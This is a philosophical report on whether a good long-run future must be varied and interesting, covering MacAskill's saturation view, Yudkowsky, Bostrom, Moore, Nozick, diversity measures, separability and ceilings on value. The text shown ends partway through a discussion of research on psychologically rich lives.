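# Should the Long-Run Future Be Diverse and Interesting, and Can Interestingness Be Objective?

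## The claim that the future should be interesting

Most writing on the ethics of the long-run future, meaning the centuries or billions of years ahead, is about whether anyone will be around and how well they will live. Some philosophers and futurists think a good future must also be varied and interesting, and that a blissful but monotonous civilisation would lack much of what matters. Their opponents think humans happen to like variety and interest, which doesn't make them valuable in themselves.

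Imagine two worlds of 1,000 people each. In the repeated world, everyone lives exactly the same life, down to the last thought, with a welfare of 10, where welfare measures how well a life goes for the person living it. In the varied world, all 1,000 lives are different, and each has a welfare of 9. Total welfare is 10,000 in the repeated world and 9,000 in the varied world. The repeated world also has higher average welfare, and equality favors neither world, since everyone within each is equally well off. Yet many people would rather the varied world existed.

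In *The Saturation View* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill gives a grander version of the pair and shows that the problem doesn't depend on adding up welfare. His argument needs only two principles, which almost every prominent theory of population ethics satisfies. Under Pareto, if the same people exist in two worlds, and some are better off in one while nobody is worse off, that world is better. Under Anonymity, two worlds with the same number of people at each level of welfare are equally good. If every life in the varied world rises from 9 to 10, and the lives stay as different from one another as before, Pareto implies that the world has improved. The improved world has 1,000 lives at 10, as the repeated world does, so Anonymity implies that those two are equally good. The repeated world is therefore better than the original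 varied world. Anyone who prefers the original varied world must reject one of the principles or deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next.

In a follow-up to *The Saturation View*, MacAskill grants that some readers think the world of copies is the best possible future, and that his view will probably not move them. But he thinks the preference for variety has a long history. Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz all held some form of the principle of plenitude, on which a perfectly good God would create many kinds of worthwhile life and not just the best kind. Baum and Owe (2024) note in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* that Aquinas thought an angel better than a stone but denied that two angels must therefore be better than an angel and a stone. This history supports the preference a little less than it seems to, because people who had to explain why God made stones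 as well as angels had a reason to want variety to be good.

The long-run version of the question is much more recent. In December 2008 and January 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, published a series of essays on what he called fun theory, which addresses the question "Will we ever run out of fun?" (LessWrong, *Fun Theory*). He was motivated partly by George Orwell's complaint that writers cannot describe a heaven where an ordinary person would want to live. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, as the human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the theme at book length in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a "solved world" where machines do everything useful better than people can, and asks what would be left to live for. According to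 Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, one aim he suggests is to increase the amount of interestingness in the universe. He does not defend this as a thesis; Hammerton's (2024) review describes the book as trying out ideas and hedging on several key questions.

### Three claims

"The future should be interesting" can mean at least three different things.

The claim that the future should be interesting can mean that it should contain many kinds of thing, which is the variety claim. Diversity, or variety, covers how many kinds a world contains, how evenly they occur and how unlike they are. For example, Baum and Owe point out that saving a rodent and a frog preserves more diversity than saving a rodent and a marsupial, because the two mammals are more alike.

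The claim can also mean that people in the future should find their lives interesting (the claim about interested lives). Interest in this sense is a state of mind in which a person is drawn to attend to something and learn about it, and boredom is the lack of it.

The claim can also mean that the world as a whole should have interestingness, the quality of deserving or rewarding attention, whether or not anybody in it notices. This is the interesting-world claim. Interestingness differs from pleasantness. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom allows that a few decades of study might permanently use up a person's interest in Shakespeare, while the enjoyment of a cup of tea renews itself.

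A world can be varied without any of its inhabitants being interested in anything. The varied world could contain 1,000 placid people, each of whom does a different small thing from childhood to death. One sorts buttons, another winds clocks, and none of them knows what the neighbours are doing. They are comfortable enough to reach a welfare of 9, but nothing has ever absorbed them.

Suppose the life in the repeated world is that of a naturalist who spends sixty years working out how species arise. Every copy is absorbed in the problem and solves it for what is, to her, the first time. All 1,000 inhabitants find their lives interesting, but they all live the same life, so a visitor who had followed one naturalist to the end would have little reason to follow another.

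In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines an interesting world without interested inhabitants, where a machine with no consciousness goes about the universe making genuine discoveries that nobody is there to savour. He is not sure such a machine is possible, and he thinks a universe without witnesses might as well not exist. G. E. Moore had earlier raised the same issue about beauty. He asked his readers to compare two uninhabited worlds, one exceedingly beautiful and one as ugly as they could conceive, and judged that there was reason to prefer the beautiful one. The legal scholar Michael Livermore disagrees in *Valuing Diversity* (2024). He holds that a world matters morally only through somebody's experience, so neither of Moore's worlds is morally better than the other. The interesting-world claim is the hardest of the three to accept in its pure form, and people who are attracted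 to it usually turn out to want someone to be there to experience the world.

Livermore and MacAskill both argue for variety of experience, which does not require the experiences to be interesting. MacAskill's list of the qualities that make one experience different in type from another includes cosiness as well as awe. Yudkowsky also wants the future to be interesting, and for him feeling interested is not enough. One of his bad futures contains a mind that constantly feels it is meeting incredible novelty when it is meeting none, and he calls that future boring.

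### Good for its own sake, and good for whom

Something has instrumental value when it is good for what it brings about, and final value when it is good for its own sake. Hardly anyone doubts that variety has instrumental value. Baum and Owe give the example of a varied set of tools, which is useful for complicated jobs. The dispute is over whether variety also has final value.

Livermore uses a story about space colonies to isolate the value of variety. A society can send out many ships whose founding populations are genetic copies of one another, or fewer ships with a unique population each. There are two practical reasons to prefer the unique ships. Different populations give some insurance against unforeseen dangers, and colonists might think less of their own projects if they knew that many near-copies were busy with the same ones. Livermore then supposes that there are enough copied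 colonies to outweigh the insurance and that the colonists do not mind being copies, so the copied plan yields more total welfare. If the unique plan still seems better in some respect, he argues, then variety of experience counts in itself.

MacAskill considers two ways of explaining that reaction away. People may have learned that variety promotes exploration and other useful things, and still feel its loss when a philosopher stipulates that it has no use. Or they may be hedging, since a varied future is more likely to contain some of whatever is truly valuable. He replies that even with both explanations in mind, the world of copies still seems worse to him. A commenter on his follow-up was unsatisfied, with some reason, because a sense of loss that came from the usefulness of novelty would feel the same. Livermore's story does better than a bare appeal to feeling, because Livermore names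 the practical benefits before removing them, but no story can remove a lifelong habit of finding variety useful. After testing their own intuitions, Baum and Owe conclude that many types of diversity have value in themselves, but that this value may be weak compared with other values.

A thing has final value if it is valued as an end, and intrinsic value if that value comes from the thing alone. Philosophers often say "intrinsic" when they mean "final", but the difference matters for interestingness. Baum and Owe give the example of Napoleon's hat, which people prize as an end even though its value depends on its relation to Napoleon. Interestingness may well have final value without intrinsic value too. If being interesting always means being interesting to some kind of mind, then no object is interesting by itself, but interestingness could still be worth wanting for its own sake.

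Each life in the repeated world has a welfare of 10, compared with 9 in the varied world, so someone about to be born into one of them and thinking only of their own welfare should pick the repeated world. Whatever makes the varied world better therefore does not make it better for anyone who lives there. The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised this objection with MacAskill, arguing that moving from copies to variety requires making some particular person's life worse and that nobody benefits in exchange.

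MacAskill answers that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not a benefit to each person. People who value art or wilderness for its own sake make the same sort of claim. How good a world is to live in and how good it is that the world exists are separate judgements, and they need not rank worlds in the same order. Livermore offers equality as a parallel. Nobody experiences the diversity of a world or the fairness of its distribution, and both are apparent only to someone who surveys the whole. The parallel is useful but imperfect, because people who value equality can usually point to someone who has less than others and might complain of it, and the repeated world contains no such person.

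MacAskill also argues from what people would want in their own lives. He says that most people, if offered an extremely long life, would choose a range of wonderful experiences over repeating the single best moment, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. If variety is good within one life, it may also be good across many. One commenter replied that people already judge a life as a whole, by its shape and history, but have less reason to judge whole worlds that way. The argument needs most support in moving from one life to many.

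### Two questions about objectivity

In this report, a matter is objective if no particular observer's feelings settle it. This raises two separate questions about interestingness. Is it an objective matter whether something is interesting? And is it an objective matter whether being interesting is good? A person can answer yes to either question and no to the other.

One case that interestingness can be objective starts with *In Praise of Boredom*, where Yudkowsky suggests that a thing is novel, roughly, when someone can learn something from it that their earlier insights do not cover. He applies much the same test in *Complex Novelty* (2008) to Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer lives as software, has altered himself to find carving table legs enthralling, and has made 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky objects that Peer learned nothing from the last leg that he had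 not learned from the earlier ones, and Peer's delight does not change that. A commenter replied that the next piece of wood might have something crawling in it, which would upset Peer's theory of table legs. This reply is about what Peer could still learn, so it rather supports the idea that there are facts here to argue about. Those facts are objective only in a weak sense, because they depend on what the learner already knows. In a stronger sense, a thing would be interesting without reference to any observer.

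None of this makes interestingness good. Yudkowsky imagines a paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It could be right about everything it had left to learn, but it would learn only while learning led to more paperclips, and then repeat the best method it knew. It could do this without any error of fact or reasoning. Yudkowsky concludes that the wish for a steady trickle of novelty is a human value that other minds need not share, though he thinks it well worth defending. On his view, then, what is interesting is objective in the weak sense, but its goodness is not objective in the strong sense of binding every rational mind.

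The opposite combination is just as coherent. Suppose that interestingness is only a matter of what grips each person. Bowling grips some people and bores others, and neither group is mistaken. It could still be objectively true that a life goes better with something gripping in it. Parents who kept a child from everything the child found fascinating would then wrong the child, regardless of how anyone felt about it.

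### Scale and control over the mind

With 1,000 lives, the choice between the two worlds is only a thought experiment, but MacAskill argues that technology could make it a real decision. In the past, societies that enforced uniformity also tended to make people worse off, so promoting welfare and promoting variety mostly required the same policy. A civilisation that could run minds as software could search for the design that yields the most welfare from given resources, then run perfect copies of it in enormous numbers. Any theory that considers only welfare levels would then imply that the civilisation should fill the universe with one kind of life. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem.

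Scale also increases the welfare given up for variety. With a trillion lives, choosing 9 over 10 gives up a trillion units of welfare, and anyone defending that choice has to explain what justifies the loss. At that scale, it is also less obvious that there would be enough interesting things to go round. Bostrom devotes many pages to this worry, according to the Bayesian Investor blog's review of *Deep Utopia* (2024).

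Control over one's own mind raises a different problem. In Bostrom's solved world, human nature has become "fully malleable". At present, a person's fascination with something is fair evidence that it is interesting, because people, unlike Peer, cannot simply decide what will fascinate them. Yudkowsky remarks that a mind willing to go as far as Peer does might as well alter itself to enjoy tic-tac-toe. Once anyone can be fascinated by anything, lives that feel interesting become easy to produce, in the repeated world as much as in the varied one. Those who still feel that the repeated world lacks something will have to look for what is missing in what its people do, or in the world as a whole, because its people will already feel interested.

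## How variety could make a whole future better

The case for variety's instrumental value needs no special theory of value, but the case for its final value does.

### Experiment and insurance

A civilisation that doesn't know how to live well has a reason to try many ways of living. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that "different experiments of living" are useful "while mankind are imperfect". The second phrase limits the argument, because nobody needs to keep running an experiment after learning the result. If a civilisation discovered for certain which kind of life was best, this argument would give it no reason to go on living the other kinds.

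Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues against expecting people to agree about what is good, even with far more time to reflect and far better advice than they have now. People agree today on the value of health and wealth partly because those things help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, people have to decide what to use them for, and their answers diverge. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might be undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which is a poor result for someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants. The paper compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

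A civilisation that fills the universe with one kind of life risks creating nothing of value if it chooses the wrong kind. Suppose that ten moral theories are equally likely to be true, and that on each theory a different kind of life is worth 10 and the other nine kinds are worth nothing. A thousand lives of one kind then have a one in ten chance of being worth 10,000, while a hundred lives of each kind are certain to be worth 1,000. Variety removes the risk, but the expected value (the average weighted by probability) is 1,000 either way. If one theory were slightly more probable than the others, creating only the kind of life it favours would have the higher expected value. Uncertainty about which theory is true therefore favours variety only for someone who is averse to risk, or who thinks the first hundred good lives matter more than the last hundred. The second view already assumes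 that additional good lives have diminishing value.

A loss of diversity could outweigh a gain in safety. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which governments can remove a 1% risk of human extinction from bioweapons by forming a strong world government, which would reduce cultural and moral diversity and tighten control over citizens. The example assumes that these changes would lower the value of all future civilisation by 5%, so a 99% chance of the full value is better than a certainty of 95% of it. However, it doesn't separate the harm of uniformity from the harm of authoritarian rule.

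Variety might also be part of what makes a life go well. A commenter on MacAskill's follow-up to the Forethought paper suggests that good relationships may require people to differ, so a friendship with your own copy would be less valuable than one with somebody else. A planner who cared only about welfare would then have to copy whole communities, and the commenter doubts that a universe of copied, improved Earths is obviously worse than a more varied one. This changes which future maximises welfare, but it can't explain a preference for the varied world over the repeated one, because a welfare of 10 already includes the value of friendship.

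### Goodness that no single life can hold

In question 47 of the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas argues that God made many different things because no single creature could adequately represent God's goodness, so others supply what each one lacks. This argument does not depend on variety being useful. He adds that God made creatures unequal as well as different because the universe would be less perfect if it contained only one grade of goodness.

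The argument can be restated without God. A hermit and a mother of eight can each realize goods that the other's life leaves out. He can reach forms of concentration that she will never have time for, and she can know forms of love that his life never calls for. A second hermit would add more of the same concentration but none of that love. This explains why copies leave some goods out, but not why anyone should want every kind of good to exist. Aquinas held that God created the world to share his goodness, so a world that represented that goodness incompletely would fall short of its purpose. A secular defender has to claim that the full range of goods is worth realizing even though nobody created the world for that purpose.

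Leibniz set a more demanding standard in section 6 of the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), where he holds that God chose the world that is simplest in its laws and richest in phenomena, as a curve can be easy to construct and yet have remarkable properties. He points out that some rule will generate a curve through any scatter of points, but that people call the scatter irregular when the rule is very complex. His standard therefore doesn't favour variety as such. The repeated world is simple but not very rich, while a thousand arbitrarily different lives might have plenty of richness and too little order.

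Leibniz is blunter in the *Theodicy* (1710), where he says that owning a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil would be a kind of poverty. But the example supports his point too easily, because a reader needs only one copy and gets almost nothing from a second. Each of the thousand naturalists in the repeated world, however, benefits from her own life, whatever the other 999 are doing.

### Wholes worth more than their parts

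Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) offers a way to defend variety without making any individual life worth less. Moore held that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. His main example is someone's awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and mere awareness, which also occurs when someone looks at a blank wall, has little value either, but together they are worth a great deal. Moore thought that a part has the same value in every whole, and that the extra value belongs to the combination.

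Under Moore's principle, the lives in the two worlds still total 10,000 and 9,000, but the varied world is better if the combination of different lives adds more than 1,000. No life loses value because it has copies. The principle makes it consistent to prefer the varied world, but it doesn't provide a reason to do so, since it would equally allow a bonus for uniformity or for having a prime number of inhabitants. It also provides no way to calculate the size of the bonus.

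To explain which wholes have the extra value, Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that something has intrinsic value to the degree that it is organically unified, and that this degree rises with both the diversity of the material and how tightly it is unified. A good painting unifies many colours and shapes, whereas a blank canvas lacks diversity and a spilled paintbox lacks unity. The repeated world resembles the canvas, and the varied world is closer to the paintbox if its inhabitants are the button-sorter, the clock-winder and 998 others who never learn what their neighbours do. On Nozick's account, a world is better when different people argue, trade and change one another's work. This ideal is more attractive than mere variety, but it gives little support for variety across a universe, because civilisations in distant galaxies that never communicate are hard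 to regard as one unified whole.

### Diminishing returns within a kind

A view that is easier to calculate with holds that each additional life of the same kind adds less value than the one before. MacAskill motivates it in his Forethought paper with two examples. Making Michelangelo's David seems worth more than making any replica of it, and the first journey to the South Pole seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. The polar example supports the view less than it seems to, because the thousandth expedition has maps and knows that the journey is possible, whereas each copied naturalist works out her problem with no help from the others. MacAskill also imagines a wonderful moment that never occurs because a very slightly better one fills the world instead. He feels that this loss is tremendous, even though nobody in this example gains from going first.

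To illustrate the view, suppose that *n* lives of one kind, each with welfare *w*, have a total value of *w* × √*n*, and that the values of different kinds add up. The repeated world has 1,000 lives of one kind at 10, so its value is 10 × √1,000, or about 316. The varied world has 1,000 kinds with one life each at 9, so its value is 1,000 × 9, or 9,000. The repeated world would match that if each of its 1,000 copies had a welfare of about 285, or if it had 810,000 copies at 10.

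The square root is only an illustration, and it discounts copies steeply. The first naturalist adds 10, the second about 4.1 and the thousandth about 0.16. In his follow-up to the Forethought paper, MacAskill says that a second copy adds almost as much as the first, since "Two bliss-clones is a lot better than one!" He prefers a curve that stays nearly straight until the number of near-duplicates becomes enormous, perhaps trillions or far more. This is more believable for the second copy, but it makes 1,000 copies at 10 worth almost 10,000, so the repeated world is better than the varied world. Anyone who prefers the varied world at a population of 1,000 needs a curve that bends more sharply than MacAskill's.

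Another defect of the square-root rule is that it treats two lives as either the same kind or wholly different. The Forethought paper replaces separate kinds with a map of possible experiences, on which similar experiences lie close together. Each good experience lights up its own point on the map and the area around it, and no point can get brighter than a fixed ceiling. A simplified version of the map is a grid of nine cells. A life in an outer cell divides its welfare equally among that cell and its neighbours, and a cell that receives *x* units in total has a brightness of *x*/(*x* + 1), which approaches 1 without reaching it. If all 1,000 naturalists occupy a cell in the middle of one side, they light six cells, and the total brightness stays below 6 however many naturalists are added. If the inhabitants of the varied world spread evenly over the eight outer cells, the total brightness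 is about 8.99, close to the limit of 9.

Rules like this can be hard on people who resemble others. Suppose one person leads a unique life and another is one of the 1,000 copies. If benefits to a copy shrink in line with the square-root rule, one unit of welfare for the unique person counts as much as about 32 units for the copy. MacAskill describes this problem as favouring "weirdos" over "normies" even when the normies are worse off, and it is a major reason he would apply his view to experiences rather than whole lives. Ordinary people can then have unusual experiences, and eccentric people can have common ones, such as toothache.

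### Whether an exact copy adds anything

A more radical position is that the second naturalist adds nothing, because there is no second experience. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Bostrom asks whether two brains in identical conscious states produce two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification). If Unification were true, the repeated world would contain one stream of experience worth 10, and even a plain sum of welfare would favour the varied world by 9,000 to 10.

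Bostrom rejects Unification mainly because of what it would permit. Someone who copied a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain and so, as far as pain is concerned, would do nothing wrong. In an infinite universe where every possible brain state already occurs somewhere by chance, nobody could ever cause a new pain or pleasure. Unification would also undermine the reason scientists trust a temperature reading, which is that accurate readings are much more common than freak errors. If identical experiences merged into one, a common reading would no longer be experienced more often than a rare one. Bostrom also finds it odd that a brain could begin to produce experience at 10:32 because it had entered a state that existed nowhere else, then stop two minutes later because it had entered a state that already existed elsewhere.

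These arguments make a good case that the second copy has her own experience, but they do not show how much it adds to the value of the world. A person can accept Duplication and still use the square-root rule, on which the second naturalist's sixty years are as real as the first's but add less value. The example of pain makes this combination harder to accept, though, because hardly anyone thinks the second copy's agony matters less than half as much as the first's.

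Unification would in any case be the wrong basis for valuing variety. As MacAskill notes in his follow-up to the Forethought paper, it gives no value to an exact copy but full value to a life that differs only in the colour of a background object. A planner could give each of the thousand naturalists a slightly different teacup and recover the full 10,000. MacAskill tried to ground his view in Unification while drafting the paper, but decided against it because the ideal future would then consist of lives that differ only trivially.

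Even counting the copies can be difficult. Bostrom imagines splitting a computer that runs a conscious mind into two computers by dividing every wire lengthwise with insulation. He thinks the second experience arises when the insulation goes in, because each half would then respond separately if it received different inputs. He argues that there can be a fractional number of identical experiences if the insulation is imperfect. The *n* in the square-root rule may therefore not be a whole number for minds that run as software.

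### Measuring variety

The teacups show that any theory of variety needs a way to measure how different things are. Ecologists need one too, for example to compare a meadow of ten grasses with a meadow of ten unrelated plants. In 2012 the mathematicians Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a family of diversity measures that take similarity into account. *How to partition diversity* (2014) describes the result as an effective number of distinct types and notes that the measures work with any notion of similarity, including genetic or functional similarity.

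The version of the index called order 2 is

D = 1 / Σᵢⱼ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to kind *i*, and Zᵢⱼ is the similarity between kinds *i* and *j*, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (no difference). The sum covers every pair of kinds, including each kind paired with itself. It gives the average similarity between two lives drawn at random, where the same life may be drawn twice. Dividing 1 by that average gives the effective number of kinds. We can also read the sum one kind at a time. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) explains that a species' "ordinariness" is its total similarity to everything in the community, so diversity is high when the average member is not ordinary.

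Leinster and Cobbold wanted the measure to meet several requirements, three of which *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists. The result should be an effective number between 1 and the number of species. Merging two identical species should change nothing, so giving the naturalists a thousand different names would still leave one effective kind. And diversity should fall when similarities rise. For 1,000 equally common kinds, it falls very fast:

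| Similarity between any two different kinds | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | about 500 |
| 0.01 | about 91 |
| 0.5 | about 2 |

A similarity of 1% removes more than 90% of the diversity. Adding more kinds hardly helps, because the index can never exceed 100 at that similarity. A million equally common kinds would count as just under 100.

The measured variety therefore depends mostly on how similar the lives are judged to be, and someone must make that judgement. The button-sorter and the clock-winder have little in common if we compare what their hands do all day, but a great deal if we compare how much their lives demand of them. Even people who agree on how far apart two lives are must choose how to convert distance into similarity. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives a standard conversion, Z = e^(−uD), in which D now stands for the distance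 between two kinds and *u* is a scaling factor. For the same lives, with all the distances equal to 1, setting *u* to 4.6 gives a similarity of 0.01 and 91 effective kinds, while setting it to 0.69 gives a similarity of 0.5 and 2 effective kinds.

We must also choose an order. *Spread* (2012) explains that higher orders give less weight to rare kinds, while order 0, when similarity is ignored, counts the kinds present. Imagine a world of 901 identical naturalists and 99 people who are each unlike everyone else. Order 0 gives 100 kinds, which is the figure people will want if they care that each form of life exists at all. Those who care what the world is mostly like will prefer order 2, which gives about 1.2.

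Whatever the choices, the index measures variety, not value. It ignores welfare, so a thousand different miserable lives score as high as a thousand different happy ones. It can also fall when a happy person comes into existence. If all 1,000 lives in the varied world have nothing in common, adding an exact copy of one lowers the index from 1,000 to about 999. With diminishing returns, an extra good life adds less than the last one but never subtracts anything.

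MacAskill's map of experiences depends on the same judgements and a few more. *Optimization and its Discontents*, from the Cosmos Institute, observes that the map's structure fixes how similar two types of experience are, how much space each takes up and how much value each can contribute. The Forethought paper suggests that the map should capture "variety worth having", and that considered judgements about value should decide what qualifies. This rules out variety in teacups, because nobody thinks differences in the colour of a cup are worth having. But if we choose a similarity measure to match our judgements about value, we can't then use it as independent evidence for them.

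### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

Separability is the principle that the value a life adds does not depend on what unaffected lives are like. Ranking outcomes by total welfare satisfies this principle, but ranking them by average welfare does not. In the early 1980s Jeff McMahan objected that the average view makes the value of having a child depend on how well off people were long ago. In Derek Parfit's illustration, a couple would have to find out how well off the ancient Egyptians were before deciding whether to have a child.

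Diminishing returns have a similar result, except that the couple must find out what the Egyptians' lives were like as well as how happy they were. If a distant galaxy that nobody here will ever know about already contains a million copies of a certain life, then under the square-root rule one more copy here, with a welfare of 10, adds about 0.005. A new kind of life with a welfare of 0.01, which is barely worth living, adds 0.01. The rule ranks the second life higher because of the copies in the distant galaxy.

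Distant lives can also reverse the ranking of the two worlds. Suppose a million copies of every life in both worlds already exist elsewhere. Adding the thousand naturalists then increases value by about 5.0, while adding the thousand different people increases it by about 4.5. Under the same rule that valued the worlds at 316 and 9,000, the repeated world now ranks higher by 10 to 9, just as it does under total welfare, because after the first million copies the square-root curve is almost straight over the next thousand.

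Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove results of this general sort. When a large enough population exists whatever we do, many theories that violate separability give nearly the same verdicts as theories that satisfy it. Average utilitarianism, for example, comes to agree with a view that counts each new life by how far its welfare exceeds the background average. Their theorems cover theories that depend only on welfare levels, so they do not apply directly to variety. In the variety case, much depends on which kinds of life the background contains. If half the varied lives were found nowhere else, those 500 would keep their full value of 9 each, and the varied world would be better by a wide margin. Anyone who uses the square-root rule would therefore need to know how many lives of each kind exist elsewhere in the universe to tell whether variety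 matters here.

Defenders of variety have several replies, one of which is that some violations of separability are worse than others. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) make this point in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, where they criticise a proposal to average welfare only among people born at about the same time, which would exclude the welfare of ancient Egyptians from modern decisions. They object that an ancient Mesoamerican had no more reason than we do to consider the welfare of Egyptians across an ocean, and that nobody should delay having a child to avoid a year when cicadas hatch. But they accept that someone who cares about inequality within a community may reasonably think it matters how well off a child's neighbours will be, because the child will stand in a morally significant relationship to them.

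A defender of variety could say that similarity is another such relationship. MacAskill's Forethought paper gives this view some support. He thinks that if perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, that would seem relevant to whether to create another or to create something new. It does seem relevant, at least to someone who knows the history and has grown tired of it. But two similar people in galaxies that will never be in contact cannot help, envy or humiliate one another as neighbours can. Resemblance alone seems more like the birth date shared by the Mesoamerican and the Egyptian than like membership of a community.

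MacAskill's other replies limit the problem. On his view each experience affects the value only of similar ones, which occupy a tiny part of the map, so aliens with very different experiences have no bearing on our choices. Within a region the curve is nearly straight until the numbers become astronomical, so in most practical decisions his view would behave almost like a sum of welfare. He compares the difference to that between Newtonian and modern physics, which nearly agree except in extreme conditions. These replies work against the objection that we would have to study ancient Egypt to decide whether to have children. They do less to support the original preference for variety, since a view that almost never departs from total welfare also almost never favours variety at its expense.

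MacAskill also accepts that this view violates separability, the principle that each life can be evaluated without regard to the rest. He treats the violation as part of the view and not as a defect, because a world is varied only if its lives differ from one another, and a theory that evaluates each life separately can't account for variety. To make this less strange, his follow-up to the Forethought paper suggests thinking of all beings as parts of one collective person, for whom what has happened in one part affects the value of what happens in another. A commenter replied that he would sooner give up his reaction to the world of copies than an abstract principle such as separability. People who find the distant galaxy obviously irrelevant have good reason to side with the commenter.

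### Upper bounds on value

Under the square-root rule, the total value of enough copies can exceed any given amount. MacAskill's ceiling on brightness prevents this, so the whole future has a maximum value. Forethought's paper on existential risk considers a simpler maximum that ignores variety. Value depends on everyone's total welfare, always rising with it but levelling off. The paper calls the idea of a maximum intuitive and gives the example of a future in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live on a restored Earth, or beyond it if they choose. Few people would give up that future for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of a better future, however good.

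If this kind of ceiling is low, almost any civilisation that survived and flourished would come close to the best possible outcome, and settling a billion more planets would improve it only slightly. People who care about the long run could then concentrate almost entirely on preventing extinction and other permanent catastrophes. The paper rejects this conclusion. For it to hold, the ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving futures to approach it, yet high enough that the present world isn't already near it. And if aliens have already brought the universe close to its ceiling, humans can change the total only slightly, and the curve is almost straight over such a small range.

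If each kind of experience can add only a limited amount of value, filling another billion planets with copies of the best life would add next to nothing, but filling them with new kinds of good life could add a great deal. MacAskill thinks approaching the overall maximum would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. In his follow-up to the Forethought paper, he concludes that even a joyful and highly diverse future could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its diversity derived from human beings. He also foresees a coordination problem. If everyone separately pursues the best life for themselves, they may all choose the same one, even though they would all prefer a world in which different groups lived differently.

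Either kind of ceiling limits how much it is reasonable to gamble. Without one, a good enough outcome can justify a bet at any odds. Someone might trade a wonderful future for a 99.9% chance of one with ten times the welfare and a 0.1% chance of nothing, and then repeat the trade. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10²². With a ceiling, a guaranteed outcome worth half the maximum is better than any gamble that offers less than a 50% chance of something good and otherwise nothing. The Forethought paper adds a reason to stop at a particular point. Once the good outcome contains nearly every valuable kind of experience in abundance, multiplying its welfare by ten only adds more of the same kinds of experience.

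An infinite universe is a problem here too. A commenter on the follow-up argues that if such a universe is varied enough, every kind of experience already occurs infinitely often, so every point on the map has reached its maximum value and nothing anyone does can improve the world. The Forethought paper had acknowledged that we may well be in this situation. One of its responses is to use numbers that include infinitely small quantities, so that an additional good life still makes an infinitely small improvement. That keeps adding a good life better than not adding it, but so small an improvement is a weak reason for parents to prefer a happy child to a miserable one, let alone for a civilisation to prefer variety.

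Suffering is an even greater problem for views on which goodness has a low ceiling. In Forethought's paper on existential risk, a hell that uses all the resources of the solar system seems to become about ten times worse if it becomes ten times larger, which suggests that badness has no floor. The paper estimates that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If badness has no floor but a future like the happy one on Earth is close to the maximum for goodness, then even a chance of slightly more than 1 in 10²² that someone will fill all those systems with suffering makes the expected value of human survival negative. The paper gives this as a reason to doubt views with a low ceiling, not as advice.

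Setting a limit on how bad a world can be leads to what MacAskill calls the problem of cheap suffering. If similar suffering has diminishing weight, then in a universe that already contains enough of it, adding a vast amount more together with one barely good life can count as an improvement. He regards his view's treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against it. It is also unclear whether variety should matter in the same way for bad things. MacAskill has a weak intuition that a hell with a different torture for each inhabitant is worse than one where the tortures are identical, but he allows a version of his view in which all suffering belongs to a single type. In that version, varied tortures are no worse than uniform ones, but as long as badness has a limit, additional suffering can still count for very little.

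*The Reified Referent*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that variety may be useful but warns that valuing it could widen the range of experience at the bad end as well as the good. Someone who shares this concern can apply diminishing returns to good experiences and count all suffering in full. MacAskill finds that this option brings back extreme gambling, because a tiny chance of enough additional suffering can then outweigh near-certain bliss.

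## Whether an interesting life or world is better than a pleasant one

Theories about the value of variety take the welfare of each life as given. Someone absorbed in her work and someone who is merely comfortable could both have a welfare of 10, and the formulas would treat them alike. These theories therefore leave open whether being interesting makes a life better for the person who lives it.

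### The psychologically rich life

Research on well-being has long distinguished happy lives, which are pleasant and satisfying, from meaningful ones, which have a sense of purpose. In *A psychologically rich life* (2022), the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate add a third kind of good life, full of varied, interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. According to *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful*, which applies the idea to entertainment, Oishi and Westgate think a happy life leads to personal satisfaction, a meaningful life to a contribution to society, and a rich life to wisdom.

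In *The Psychologically Rich Life Questionnaire*, Oishi, Choi and colleagues (2019) count an interesting experience as rich only if it changes the person's perspective. The experience need not feel good or improve anyone's character. Their examples are two widows from fiction, Renée in Muriel Barbery's *The Elegance of the Hedgehog* and Aaliya in Rabih Alameddine's *An Unnecessary Woman*. Neither has much money or any plan to make the world better, and Renée complains that her existence is pointless. But both live through great novels and poetry and feel everything from envy to joy, and the psychologists believe both led good lives.

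Oishi and colleagues measure richness by asking people how much they agree with 17 statements, such as that their life has been psychologically rich or would make a good movie. When about 200 American students answered twice, two weeks apart, their two scores correlated at 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. People who knew the students well also rated them, and those ratings had a modest correlation of 0.35 with the students' own, though the figure for life satisfaction was only 0.42. Richness correlated with life satisfaction, pleasant emotion and a sense of meaning at between 0.43 and 0.56. Students with richer lives therefore tended to be happier, but richness shared less than a third of its variation with any one of these measures.

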